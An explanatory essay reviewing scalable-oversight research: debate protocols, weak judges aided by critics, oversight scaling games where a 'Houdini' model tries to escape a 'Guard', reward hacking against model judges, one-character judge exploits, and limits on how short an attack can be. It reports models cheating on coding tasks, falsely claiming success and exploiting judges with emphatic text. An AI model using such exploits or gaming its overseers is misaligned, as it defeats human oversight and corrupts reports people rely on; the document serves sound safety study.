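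Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her gains small on average without needing much more computing power than hers. How much more he may need depends on the number of subclaims per round. The bound on his work contains the factor q × 2<sup>3q</sup> for q subclaims, which is 128 for two subclaims and about ten billion for ten. Alice therefore has to split her argument into very few parts at a time.

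The main assumption is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those positive studies would have to be mistaken to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each has a 5% chance of being mistaken, the majority verdict has at most a 20% chance of changing. If a conclusion instead depends on 100 subclaims all being true, ρ is 100.

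Stability also limits how deep the debate can go. An honest Alice is guaranteed an expected payoff of only 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> in a debate of depth d, which is 1 in 4,096 if ρ is 4 and d is 5. Bob's estimates have to be accurate enough that a dishonest Alice can't gain that much from their errors, and the work this takes grows with the square of the accuracy. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier preprint, whose main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability.)

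The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. This is safe, but it may exclude many answers people want. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. An honest Alice must also know whether each subclaim in her argument is true, so the protocol doesn't help with the physicist whose confidence is hard to explain.

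There is little practical evidence so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe their study as the first end-to-end test of the protocol with trained language models, using long reading tasks with checkable answers. They designed the rewards to match the theory but still found misaligned incentives.

### What a weaker judge does with a critic

Early experiments with natural-language debate gave mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* cites promising results with human debaters in 2023 and language models in 2024, but notes that an earlier attempt to train models as debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. The paper reports the first training run that significantly improved it.

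*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a stronger model as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model of the same family as judge. The proposer solved a programming, logic or maths problem. The critic decided whether it agreed and explained why, and the judge ruled on whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer explained its solution to the judge without a critic.

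| Task | Debaters / judge | Gain in judge's accuracy over consultancy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 | 5.0 to 17.5 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.9 | 4.2 to 17.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 | 1.0 to 4.1 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 | 1.8 to 8.1 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.4 |
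| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 | 5.2 to 9.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 | −0.4 to 3.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | −2.2 to 3.4 |

The critic helped clearly in five of the eight cases, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. Where the critic didn't help, the judge often summarised the arguments instead of checking them, or made basic arithmetic mistakes when it did check. In other cases the judge was already about as good as the critic at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

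Debate's gain over consultancy came partly from how badly consultancy did. For the gpt-oss pair on maths, the judge did about as well when it saw only the solution as when it saw a debate. In consultancy, the proposer's extra explanations had made the judge more likely to accept wrong answers.

A good critic can help a judge even if the judge notices little itself. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, how often it reached the right verdict) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because critics make mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges mostly accepted what the critic said, even though the prompt told them to check for themselves. If so, the critic was in effect the overseer, and a dishonest critic would have been very dangerous.

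This study shows that a capable helper can find another model's unintentional mistakes. Finding an error that someone has hidden is harder, and the study didn't test it, since the proposers weren't trying to deceive anyone and the critics weren't trying to win. A commenter objected that the setup was just a more complicated grader and that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case.

### How success falls as the gap grows

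In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight depends on the difference in strength between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight.

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
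- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a Python program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, Houdini role-plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, and a third model narrates what happens.

They described strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the two players have ratings E<sub>G</sub> and E<sub>H</sub> in a game, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

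With equal ratings, this is 50%. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, it is 1/11, or about 9%, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

The headline figures use a 400-point gap in *general* ability, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. This gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The stronger model isn't necessarily better at hiding backdoors by the same margin, so they fitted separate lines relating general ability to skill in each role of each game.

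At a 400-point gap in general ability, the fitted lines give the overseer a 51.7% chance of success in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. These predictions already allow for oversight in stages, where each model oversees a slightly stronger one that then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with a 90% chance each would all succeed 73% of the time. Staging helps when the skill of the overseer (Guard) grows faster with general ability than that of the model it oversees (Houdini).

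Backdoor Code is the game closest to the question here. Houdini's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the Guard's barely rose. The stronger Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked at all. A working backdoor from a stronger model was no more likely to get past the Guard, so the difference in ratings may not mean that exploiting gets easier faster than noticing does. Even the strongest Houdinis didn't win significantly more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the predicted 10.0% seems to depend on the lines continuing well beyond the games the models played.

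The results are good reason to expect oversight to fail often when the gap in strength is large, but I put little weight on the exact percentages.

 The models only acted out deception because a prompt told them to, and none of them had trained against the Guards they faced.

### Errors where reviewers are least likely to look

Training against an overseer could change which errors remain. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do alignment research, assuming that they aren't deliberately sabotaging the work. The agents help produce a safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next generation of agents is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Much of this work has no clear test of success, and people judge it badly. For example, someone must decide how much an experiment on a small model reveals about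 a larger one.

The argument is that training rewards research that reviewers approve of. Only the errors that reviewers catch lower the score, so training removes those and leaves the rest. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

This seems right, but a higher concentration of subtle errors doesn't by itself make the research worse. Suppose a body of work has 90 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. They miss 18 errors. If training removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, nine of each remain, and reviewers miss nine of those 18. They now miss 50% of the errors rather than 18%, but half as many errors as before.

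The danger is greater if training scores convincing wrong results above honest ones, because it will then also create subtle errors. Reviewers might also see fewer obvious errors and conclude that the work has become reliable throughout. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may produce so much research that people review it hastily, and may make mistakes no human would make. In one of their examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

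The paper's examples from current models don't settle the question. It cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misrepresent their work, but they count only cases that somebody caught, and the paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

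*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind, reports a better test, in which they trained a model on competition maths problems with another language model as the judge. The judge didn't have the answers, but the researchers did. The judge's scores rose throughout training, while the share of correct solutions soon peaked and then fell. This happened in every setup they tried without a debate opponent. Training must therefore have produced more wrong solutions that the judge accepted, as the more dangerous version of the argument predicts.

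The experiment used a fixed judge and problems with definite answers, so it can't show how quickly the same thing would happen with human reviewers of research. People can learn from mistakes discovered later, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that this correction is unreliable for safety assessments, because the mistake may be discovered only after developers have deployed a dangerous system.

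Their paper also describes a failure that reviewers could miss even if every piece of research were sound. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 20%. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time won't see the difference. Bob's estimates in prover–estimator debate can represent such links among a few subclaims, but the computation required grows far too quickly to do this for dozens.

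In the maths experiment, when a second, opposing model called Bob criticised each solution before the judge ruled, the share of correct solutions reached a higher peak and then levelled off instead of falling. Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best accuracy from training on the true answers.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Besides pointing out real mistakes, he used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of his visible criticism, he fooled the judge so often that accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton imposed a limit to prevent this, but they acknowledge that it may have kept him from explaining some of the subtler flaws.

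## Short messages and narrow channels

In that maths experiment, a limit on the length of Bob's criticism kept him from fooling the judge too often. A limit like this relies on the claim in its channel sense, that a warning about a flaw fits into a shorter message than an attack does. If an overseer reads at most L bits at a time, the limit works for a flaw v when

N(v) ≤ L < E(v),

where N(v) is now the length of the shortest useful warning and E(v) the length of the shortest attack. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) If some attack is shorter than some warning that the overseer needs, no choice of L works for both.

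### Naming one line in a million

A line number in a million-line program takes about 20 bits, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. Four random letters carry about as much information. A message that persuades a judge to do something he would otherwise refuse to do presumably has to be much longer.

*Debate is efficient with your time* contains an exact version of this for circuits of logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer. If she cheats, Bob gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, then Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates this comes to

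log<sub>2</sub> s + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million gates. Alice has written a million bits and the judge ignores almost all of them.

The judge can't manage with much less. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to reach any of them. A judge that reads ℓ bits in total can reach only about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> places, so it needs to read at least about log<sub>2</sub> n bits. Letting the judge choose its readings at random and make some mistakes lowers this minimum by only about three bits.

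The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows the circuit. Nobody has yet shown that debates between real language models need so few readings, or that the result holds when the judge is a model whose workings the debaters can't inspect.

In practice, the limit is harder to meet because it has to cover everything the judge reads that an attacker wrote. In the proof, Bob's pointer leads to three single bits, but a reviewer who follows a line number reads the whole line and probably the function around it. If Alice wrote the program, the reviewer may read several thousand characters of her text because of a 20-bit pointer.

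Irving and colleagues would handle long answers by having the debaters reveal only small parts of them. If one debater, Bob, proposes a harmful 100-page document, the other, Alice, can warn the judge while most of it is still hidden. Her short warning protects the judge from a long attack, provided the passages she reveals are harmless by themselves.

### The context a pointer needs

A line number is useful only to a judge who has the program, can read the language and knows what the program is supposed to do. Irving and colleagues consider a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. She can give the page number in about 12 bits, but the judge doesn't know what most of the words in the lemma mean.

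Their answer is to continue the debate until the debaters disagree about only one logical step. Suppose they agree that a certain functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the first functor is therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows, so Alice loses. She can't switch to disputing another step, because she began by saying where the *first* mistake was.

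Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might sneak in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw, or a debate might run to 100 statements when the judge can only keep three in mind at once. They point out that an amateur can judge a game of Go this way, by checking each move against the rules and then counting the score, but suspect that people would make more mistakes judging arguments that way.

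If the judge can't understand a warning without extra context, that context counts toward N(v). A 12-bit pointer that makes sense only after 10,000 words of explanation is really a 10,000-word warning, which leaves plenty of room for an attack. A judge who learns the subject from a textbook before the debate is in a much better position than one who learns it from Alice.

The helper's channel can be wider than the judge's. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on its way to an output. They think this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Bob could then notice a lie through a very wide channel, but he would still need a short message that the judge can understand.

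### Christiano's measure of complexity

Counting characters is a poor way to measure how much room an attack needs, because a long message can be routine and a short one very strange. Christiano instead measures how unlikely a message is. He imagines picking a question Q at random, using a mixture of strategies that aren't actively malicious, and writes μ(Q) for the probability that Q comes up. Its complexity is

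k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, an attack that comes up once in a thousand random questions has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million has about 20.

He uses this to explain how security amplification might work, with a group of agents becoming harder to attack than any one of them by splitting up a task. Let k<sub>A</sub> be the complexity of the simplest attack on one agent, and k<sub>0</sub> the complexity of the foundational questions, which are too simple to split. He hopes that k<sub>A</sub> > k<sub>0</sub>, so that all the foundational questions are safe. If the group splits everything else into strictly simpler pieces, an input of complexity k<sub>A</sub> reaches the individual agents only as pieces below k<sub>A</sub>, which can't contain an attack. An attack on the group must then be more complex than k<sub>A</sub>. Building a group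 out of such groups raises the minimum complexity of an attack again.

The pieces don't automatically become simpler. Half of the time, Christiano's random process works by picking a random question and then picking one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. Suppose every question has N subquestions, and the subquestion Q′ comes up in answering each of the questions Q<sub>1</sub>, Q<sub>2</sub> and so on. Then

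μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q<sub>1</sub>) + μ(Q<sub>2</sub>) + …) / 2N.

Q′ is sure to be simpler than the original question if the original accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. The factor of 2 comes from the process using this strategy half of the time, and the factor of N from having to pick the right one of N subquestions. With 16 subquestions, the threshold is 1/32, or 2<sup>−5</sup>, so each subquestion has to lose about 5 bits of information about where it came from.

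For example, the subquestion "When did this event happen?" could come up in answering either "Did this event help cause the Great Depression?" or "Was this event a consequence of the Spanish flu?" Suppose 64 equally likely questions lead to it, each with a complexity of 40 bits. Together they have probability 2<sup>−34</sup>, and dividing by 32 gives 2<sup>−39</sup>, so the subquestion has a complexity of at most 39 bits. If only 16 questions led to it, the bound would be 41 bits, which is no improvement on the original 40. The bound also doesn't improve if the subquestion repeats the whole original question, because no information is discarded.

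Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition and hopes that someone will find a better one. A group can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. In his example, a group first asks what the user wants and then asks which action is best according to the answer. Neither question is an attack, but if the first answer is slightly wrong, the group optimises for the wrong thing. He also worries that ideas could spread through a large group because they are good at spreading, and become dangerous in their own right.

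### Between 27 and 100 bits

Christiano also guesses how much a careful human overseer could safely read. He would feel pretty safe relying on 10<sup>8</sup> random questions not containing an attack, and pretty unsafe with 10<sup>30</sup>. He isn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. This means that reading about 27 bits is probably safe and reading about 100 bits probably isn't.

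The lower figure has some practical basis because people could test it. He estimates that ten people trying one question every 30 seconds would get through about two million a year, so 10<sup>8</sup> questions would take 50 years. He expects that choosing the questions with a little care would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often. A hundredfold gain would cut that time to six months. For 10<sup>30</sup> questions, even a thousandfold gain would leave about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> years of work.

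William Saunders, who wrote an analysis of Christiano's approach, worked out roughly how much content this allows.

| Kind of input | 10<sup>8</sup> possibilities | 10<sup>30</sup> possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

Typical English gets more words because it is predictable, so each word carries less information than one picked at random.

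A bare warning fits easily into ten words, since 10<sup>8</sup> different messages are enough to identify any of a million lines and any of 100 kinds of flaw. An explanation of why the line is wrong usually won't fit, so this overseer would need to get it in pieces.

### Meta-execution and the lookup table

Christiano designed meta-execution to break work into pieces. Its basic object is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or agents. An agent that receives a message sees the text and the pointers, but not what the pointers lead to. It can follow a pointer, create a new agent, send a message to an agent and read the reply, or finish by replying to the message it received.

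Suppose an agent has to find the smallest item in a list. It sees a pointer to the first item, a pointer to the rest of the list, and a pointer to an agent that can compare two items. It asks a new agent for the smallest item in the rest and gets back a pointer to it. It then asks the comparing agent which of the two items is smaller and replies with the pointer to that one, without ever reading an item itself.

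Nothing in the system changes after it is created. When one agent asks another a question, this creates a new copy that remembers the question and leaves the original unchanged. Christiano chose this design so that agents don't have to work out when they can safely change something that others are using. It should also limit the damage from an attack, since a corrupted agent can send bad replies but can't rewrite the messages that other agents hold. Each agent has a budget of operations, which it must share with any agent it asks for help, and it has to reply when the budget runs out.

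Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer that people tend to confuse when they discuss amplification. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day on an input and reads as much of it as she can. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else along by pointer. He thinks Christiano's hopes for security rest on low-bandwidth overseers, because one corrupted high-bandwidth overseer could easily spread the attack to others.

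If the overseer can receive only a finite set of inputs, developers could write down her response to each one in advance and replace her with a lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a task could be accomplished by consulting such a table many times should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could accomplish it. At 30 seconds per entry, a table with 10<sup>8</sup> entries would take about 400 working years to fill in. A large company could do this much work, and could also check the entries for attacks before using any of them.

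The table can contain only what people can spell out in small steps. The group therefore loses the ability to translate French, because someone who learned the language from thousands of examples can't necessarily explain how she translates it. Christiano hopes that the group can still learn to use outside help safely, such as a human translator. He also hopes that the remaining skills are enough for a large enough group to work out anything else it needs, but nobody has shown this.

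As Saunders came to understand it, an AI system with a high-bandwidth overseer learns to reason by copying people, while one with a low-bandwidth overseer learns from an explicit account of how to reason, which people have to work out first, including for hard philosophical questions. Understanding the approach this way made him more nervous about it.

A group may be able to do some tasks that seem to require seeing everything at once, even if no member does. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and keeps narrowing the claim until it concerns a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He believes the honest debater can win quite easily, and that a group could therefore recognise a cat without any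 member seeing the picture.

### Debates over four or six pixels

Irving and colleagues ran a small test of how much a very narrow channel can carry. An honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, with a total of four pixels in one version and six in another.

| Pixels the judge sees | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins if the liar can change its claim | Honest player's wins if the liar commits in advance |
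|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a false digit helped the honest player more than adding two pixels did. With four pixels, the commitment raised the honest player's win rate by 25.5 percentage points, although naming one of nine false digits takes just over 3 bits. When the liar was free to change its claim, two more pixels raised the win rate by only 14.7 points, although specifying their positions in a 28-by-28 image takes about 19 bits.

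Commitment helps because the honest player then knows which lie to refute. If the liar says the digit is an 8, the honest player can choose pixels that make an 8 unlikely and needn't worry about a 3. Without commitment, the same two or three pixels have to work against all nine possible lies. Move order also mattered much more without commitment. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second and 51.0% when moving first. With commitment, the figures were 86.7% and 83.8%.

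The liar still won on 14.8% of images in the four-pixel game with commitment, although it chose only two of the pixels. The positions of two pixels take less than 20 bits to specify, so the liar could exploit this judge's flaws through a channel well below Christiano's 27 bits. His figure was a guess about a thoughtful, well-briefed human, while this judge was a small neural network without those advantages.

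Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with a photo of a cat or a dog. The debaters could talk freely to the judge, but each could reveal only one pixel. The judge could still learn about pixels that stayed hidden. If Alice lies about a pixel's color, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he leaves it hidden, he concedes that she is right. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult once the players were skilled.

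### Short attacks on model judges

Irving and colleagues think one short sentence is unlikely to subvert a human judge. For AI judges, there is direct evidence that very short inputs can at least produce a wrong verdict. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked only whether the response matched the correct answer. Some of the responses had practically no content, and the shortest was a single character.

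Acceptance rates varied widely between judges. On one set of questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 accepted an average of 66.2% of these empty responses, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, 10.4% for GPT-4o, 0.9% for o1 and 0.7% for Claude 4. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger judges weren't reliably safer, and neither asking the judge to reason first nor taking a majority vote reliably helped.

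A single character carries less than 8 bits, so E(v) was tiny for the weaker judges. Attacks this short are also the easiest to find in advance, because there are so few candidates that a developer can try every one-character response on a thousand questions in an afternoon.

The flaw was easy to fix once somebody knew about it. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. They then trained new judges on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary training examples. The new judges accepted almost none of the empty responses, including kinds that weren't in the training data. The smaller of the two also agreed closely with human graders on normal answers.

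Longer inputs leave more room for an attack, but extra length does little by itself. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Their accuracy stayed close to 100% when the researchers added long neutral paragraphs over several rounds, and fell much further after a single persuasive paragraph. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), where language models tried to persuade one another, raising the limit on message length made the persuader more successful, especially on questions with objective answers, though overlong messages could dilute the effect.

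Irving and colleagues had in mind a judge that starts doing dangerous things for the attacker, which is a much larger failure than a wrong grade. But in training, an exploit only has to produce a wrong grade to succeed.

### Message length and human persuasion

No experiment on human persuasion has tested whether one sentence can subvert a careful judge. Researchers have instead measured how much ordinary people change their political opinions after reading messages of different lengths. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared a single 200-word message with a conversation that lasted seven turns on average. The conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the single message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect.

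The same study shows how small choices add up over a conversation. For some models, the researchers generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model picked the one it expected to be most persuasive. With open models this raised the effect by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, though frontier models gained much less. Picking one of 12 replies takes 3.6 bits, so seven turns come to about 25 bits of selection. That is close to the amount Christiano considers probably safe, and it had a measurable but modest effect. (His figure is for random questions rather than a model's replies, so the comparison is loose.)

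In June 2026, researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities also tested message length. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and skilled humans argued for positions on British policy in text conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, who picked the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. In one condition, the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' typical message length and speed.

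| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | — |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |

Unrestricted AI moved opinions about 14 points more than a non-political chat did. Restricting the length and speed of its messages removed all of its advantage over the coached debaters, but about 70% of its effect remained. Conversations with both versions lasted around 6.5 turns, and the restricted AI used about 350 words instead of 1,900. The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

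The length limit also reduced the qualities a judge should want more than those he should be wary of. People rated the restricted AI almost 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only six or seven points lower on how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was. A tight limit in a debate could therefore weaken Bob's honest explanation more than Alice's charm.

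The study's results on noticing are more worrying. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. These people had no opponent to point out the false claims, so the result doesn't count against debate, but it does suggest that an unaided judge would often fail to notice false statements that are influencing him.

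The AI also affected donations. In another experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, and the AI raised more than three times as much additional money as professional canvassers did. But most of the change in opinion was temporary. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Donations no longer differed detectably after about four and a half months.

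Moving someone 14 points on a policy question is very far from getting them to betray their employer, and some of that movement may be a reasonable response to new facts. The experiments give no reason to think that a single sentence could subvert a judge. But persuasion fell much more slowly than the word count, which is good reason to doubt that messages become harmless below some length.

### One bit per episode

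A limit on each message doesn't limit the total over many messages. An overseer who reads 27 bits at a time and remembers them has read 108 bits after four messages, which is more than Christiano's unsafe figure. Using a fresh copy of the overseer for each message avoids this, as meta-execution does by leaving the original agent unchanged. People can't be reset, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations with an AI system would accumulate.

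Each verdict also gives the system in training some information about what the judge accepts. If the judge returns one bit per episode, win or lose, it can leak up to a million bits over a million episodes. Finding one flaw among 10<sup>8</sup> possible inputs takes only 27 bits, so an attacker who could rule out half of the remaining candidates with each verdict would need 27 episodes.

Most attackers will do much worse than that, because a verdict carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely. If a verdict comes out as a win with probability p, it carries on average

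−p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits. For an attacker who guesses blindly among 10<sup>8</sup> inputs, this is about 0.0000003 bits per guess, and a million guesses have only a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The danger is greatest when near misses also score slightly better than other answers, since training can then move towards the flaw step by step.

Zhao and colleagues discovered their flaw in a training run of this kind. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, output only yes or no for each answer. The model in training still came to produce responses of fewer than 30 tokens with no reasoning, and the judge consistently accepted them. In the digit experiment, the players' search simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge to evaluate how they would turn out, so the liar had a great deal of information about the judge before it revealed anything.

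Adding noise to the verdicts slows the leak but doesn't stop it. If the judge randomly reverses 10% of its verdicts, each one can still carry up to 0.53 bits, which adds up to as much as 530,000 bits over a million episodes. Using fewer verdicts would help more, but training needs them. Irving and colleagues expect that people won't have time to judge every debate, and suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and using its predictions for most debates. A system in training could then test its arguments on the predictor far more often than any person would allow.

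Developers could also replace the judge from time to time, so that a system can't use what it has learned about the old one. That works only if the new judge has different flaws. The empty responses that Zhao and colleagues collected fooled judges from several developers, and human judges probably share even more flaws.

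## Conservative evaluation and the cost of false alarms

An overseer who can't list her own flaws might still be safe if she is allowed to reject anything she can't vouch for. She then doesn't have to work out what an attack would do, or even whether there is one. Christiano relied on this when he told Wentworth that he would reject a program if he couldn't tell that it would halt.

Under this rule, an attack that only puzzles the overseer fails. It succeeds only if it makes her confident that it is harmless, and some flaws create that confidence. The grader that gives credit for any citation never flags an invented one as doubtful, so letting it reject doubtful answers wouldn't help.

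Christiano (2016) discussed the idea with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI alignment researcher, using the example of an AI system that has to make a safe burrito. Its developers may not think to warn it against botulinum toxin. The hope is that if the system makes only what is *definitely* a burrito, based on the good examples it has seen, it will leave out the toxin. Christiano didn't think developers needed to build in this caution, because if they have a judge that recognises good burritos given enough time, a system that can learn what is definitely a burrito will earn a high reward by making only those. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumes a judge that can't be fooled by poisons its builders didn't know about.

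Christiano answered that the judge probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the producer, though he wasn't certain. If the judge examines 1% of the burritos, she can use 50 times the resources on each that the producer did, and the total rises by only half. This works for training, where a system that is sometimes caught learns to avoid what gets caught, but it doesn't protect anyone who eats a poisoned burrito from the unexamined 99%.

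### Rejecting whole models

Hubinger applied the same idea to whole models when he suggested retraining any that the overseer was unsure about. The overseer's doubts would then lengthen training without making the models less safe.

Dai objected that the overseer might doubt too much. A safe method has to stay competitive, meaning that it must produce systems about as capable as those that less careful developers can build at a similar cost. Suppose the overseer can vouch for only one in 20 of the models that are fine. Developers who keep training models until one passes will then train, on average, 20 good ones to get one they can use. Hubinger himself didn't expect this approach to be very competitive, so he preferred to reward transparency during training.

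Dai saw the same drawback in the quantilizer, a remedy he had suggested himself. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of the actions that a trusted source would propose, instead of taking the highest-scoring action it can find. If one in 10,000 of the source's proposals is an exploit, exploits can make up at most 1% of the quantilizer's choices, however well they score. But if one proposal in a million is a brilliant plan, it will choose that plan at most once in 10,000 attempts, while an ordinary optimiser would look for it every time. Dai asked how conservative such a system would need to be and how to analyse the trade-off. Hubinger replied that competitiveness would mostly depend on how good the amplified overseer's own answers were and how much the oversight added to the cost. That seems right, but it leaves open how often the overseer would be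 in doubt.

Irving and colleagues are less worried about the loss. They write that if systems trained without debate turn out stronger, those systems may also be less trustworthy, and that people could wait for a safe method to catch up and still get most of the value. This holds only if the delay is acceptable, which it may not be to a developer with a less cautious competitor.

### How many alarms are real

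The *detection rate* d is the share of attacks that a checker flags, and the *false-alarm rate* f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Neither number tells an overseer how likely a flagged output is to be an attack, because that also depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction p of all outputs are attacks, the share of flagged outputs that are attacks is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose one output in 1,000 is an attack, and the checker catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs. Among 100,000 outputs, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless outputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged outputs, or 1.9%, are attacks. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,050 harmless outputs.

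How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. An overseer who discards flagged outputs loses 5% of the useful ones, which may be acceptable. If a person spends ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 850 hours, or nine hours for every attack caught. If an agent has to stop at every alarm, it has a 0.6% chance of finishing a harmless 100-step task without interruption.

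The 95% is also an average over some collection of attacks, and an attacker doesn't have to choose from that collection at random. If there are 20 equally common kinds of attack, for example, the checker might always catch 19 of them and never the other. An attacker who works out which kind it misses will use only that kind, so the checker will catch none of their attacks while raising as many false alarms as before. Blind search against a fixed checker can have the same effect.

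| 100 attacks among 100,000 outputs | Attacks flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Attacks among flagged outputs | Attacks among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of average difficulty | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 1 in 18,982 |
| Attacks that look just like harmless outputs | 5 | 4,995 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Attacks that the checker never flags | 0 | 4,995 | none | 1 in 950 |

In the last row, an output that passed the check is slightly more likely to be an attack than an unchecked one. An overseer could make the checker stricter, but if attacks look just like harmless outputs, the detection rate can rise only as fast as the false-alarm rate.

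### Reviewers for coding agents

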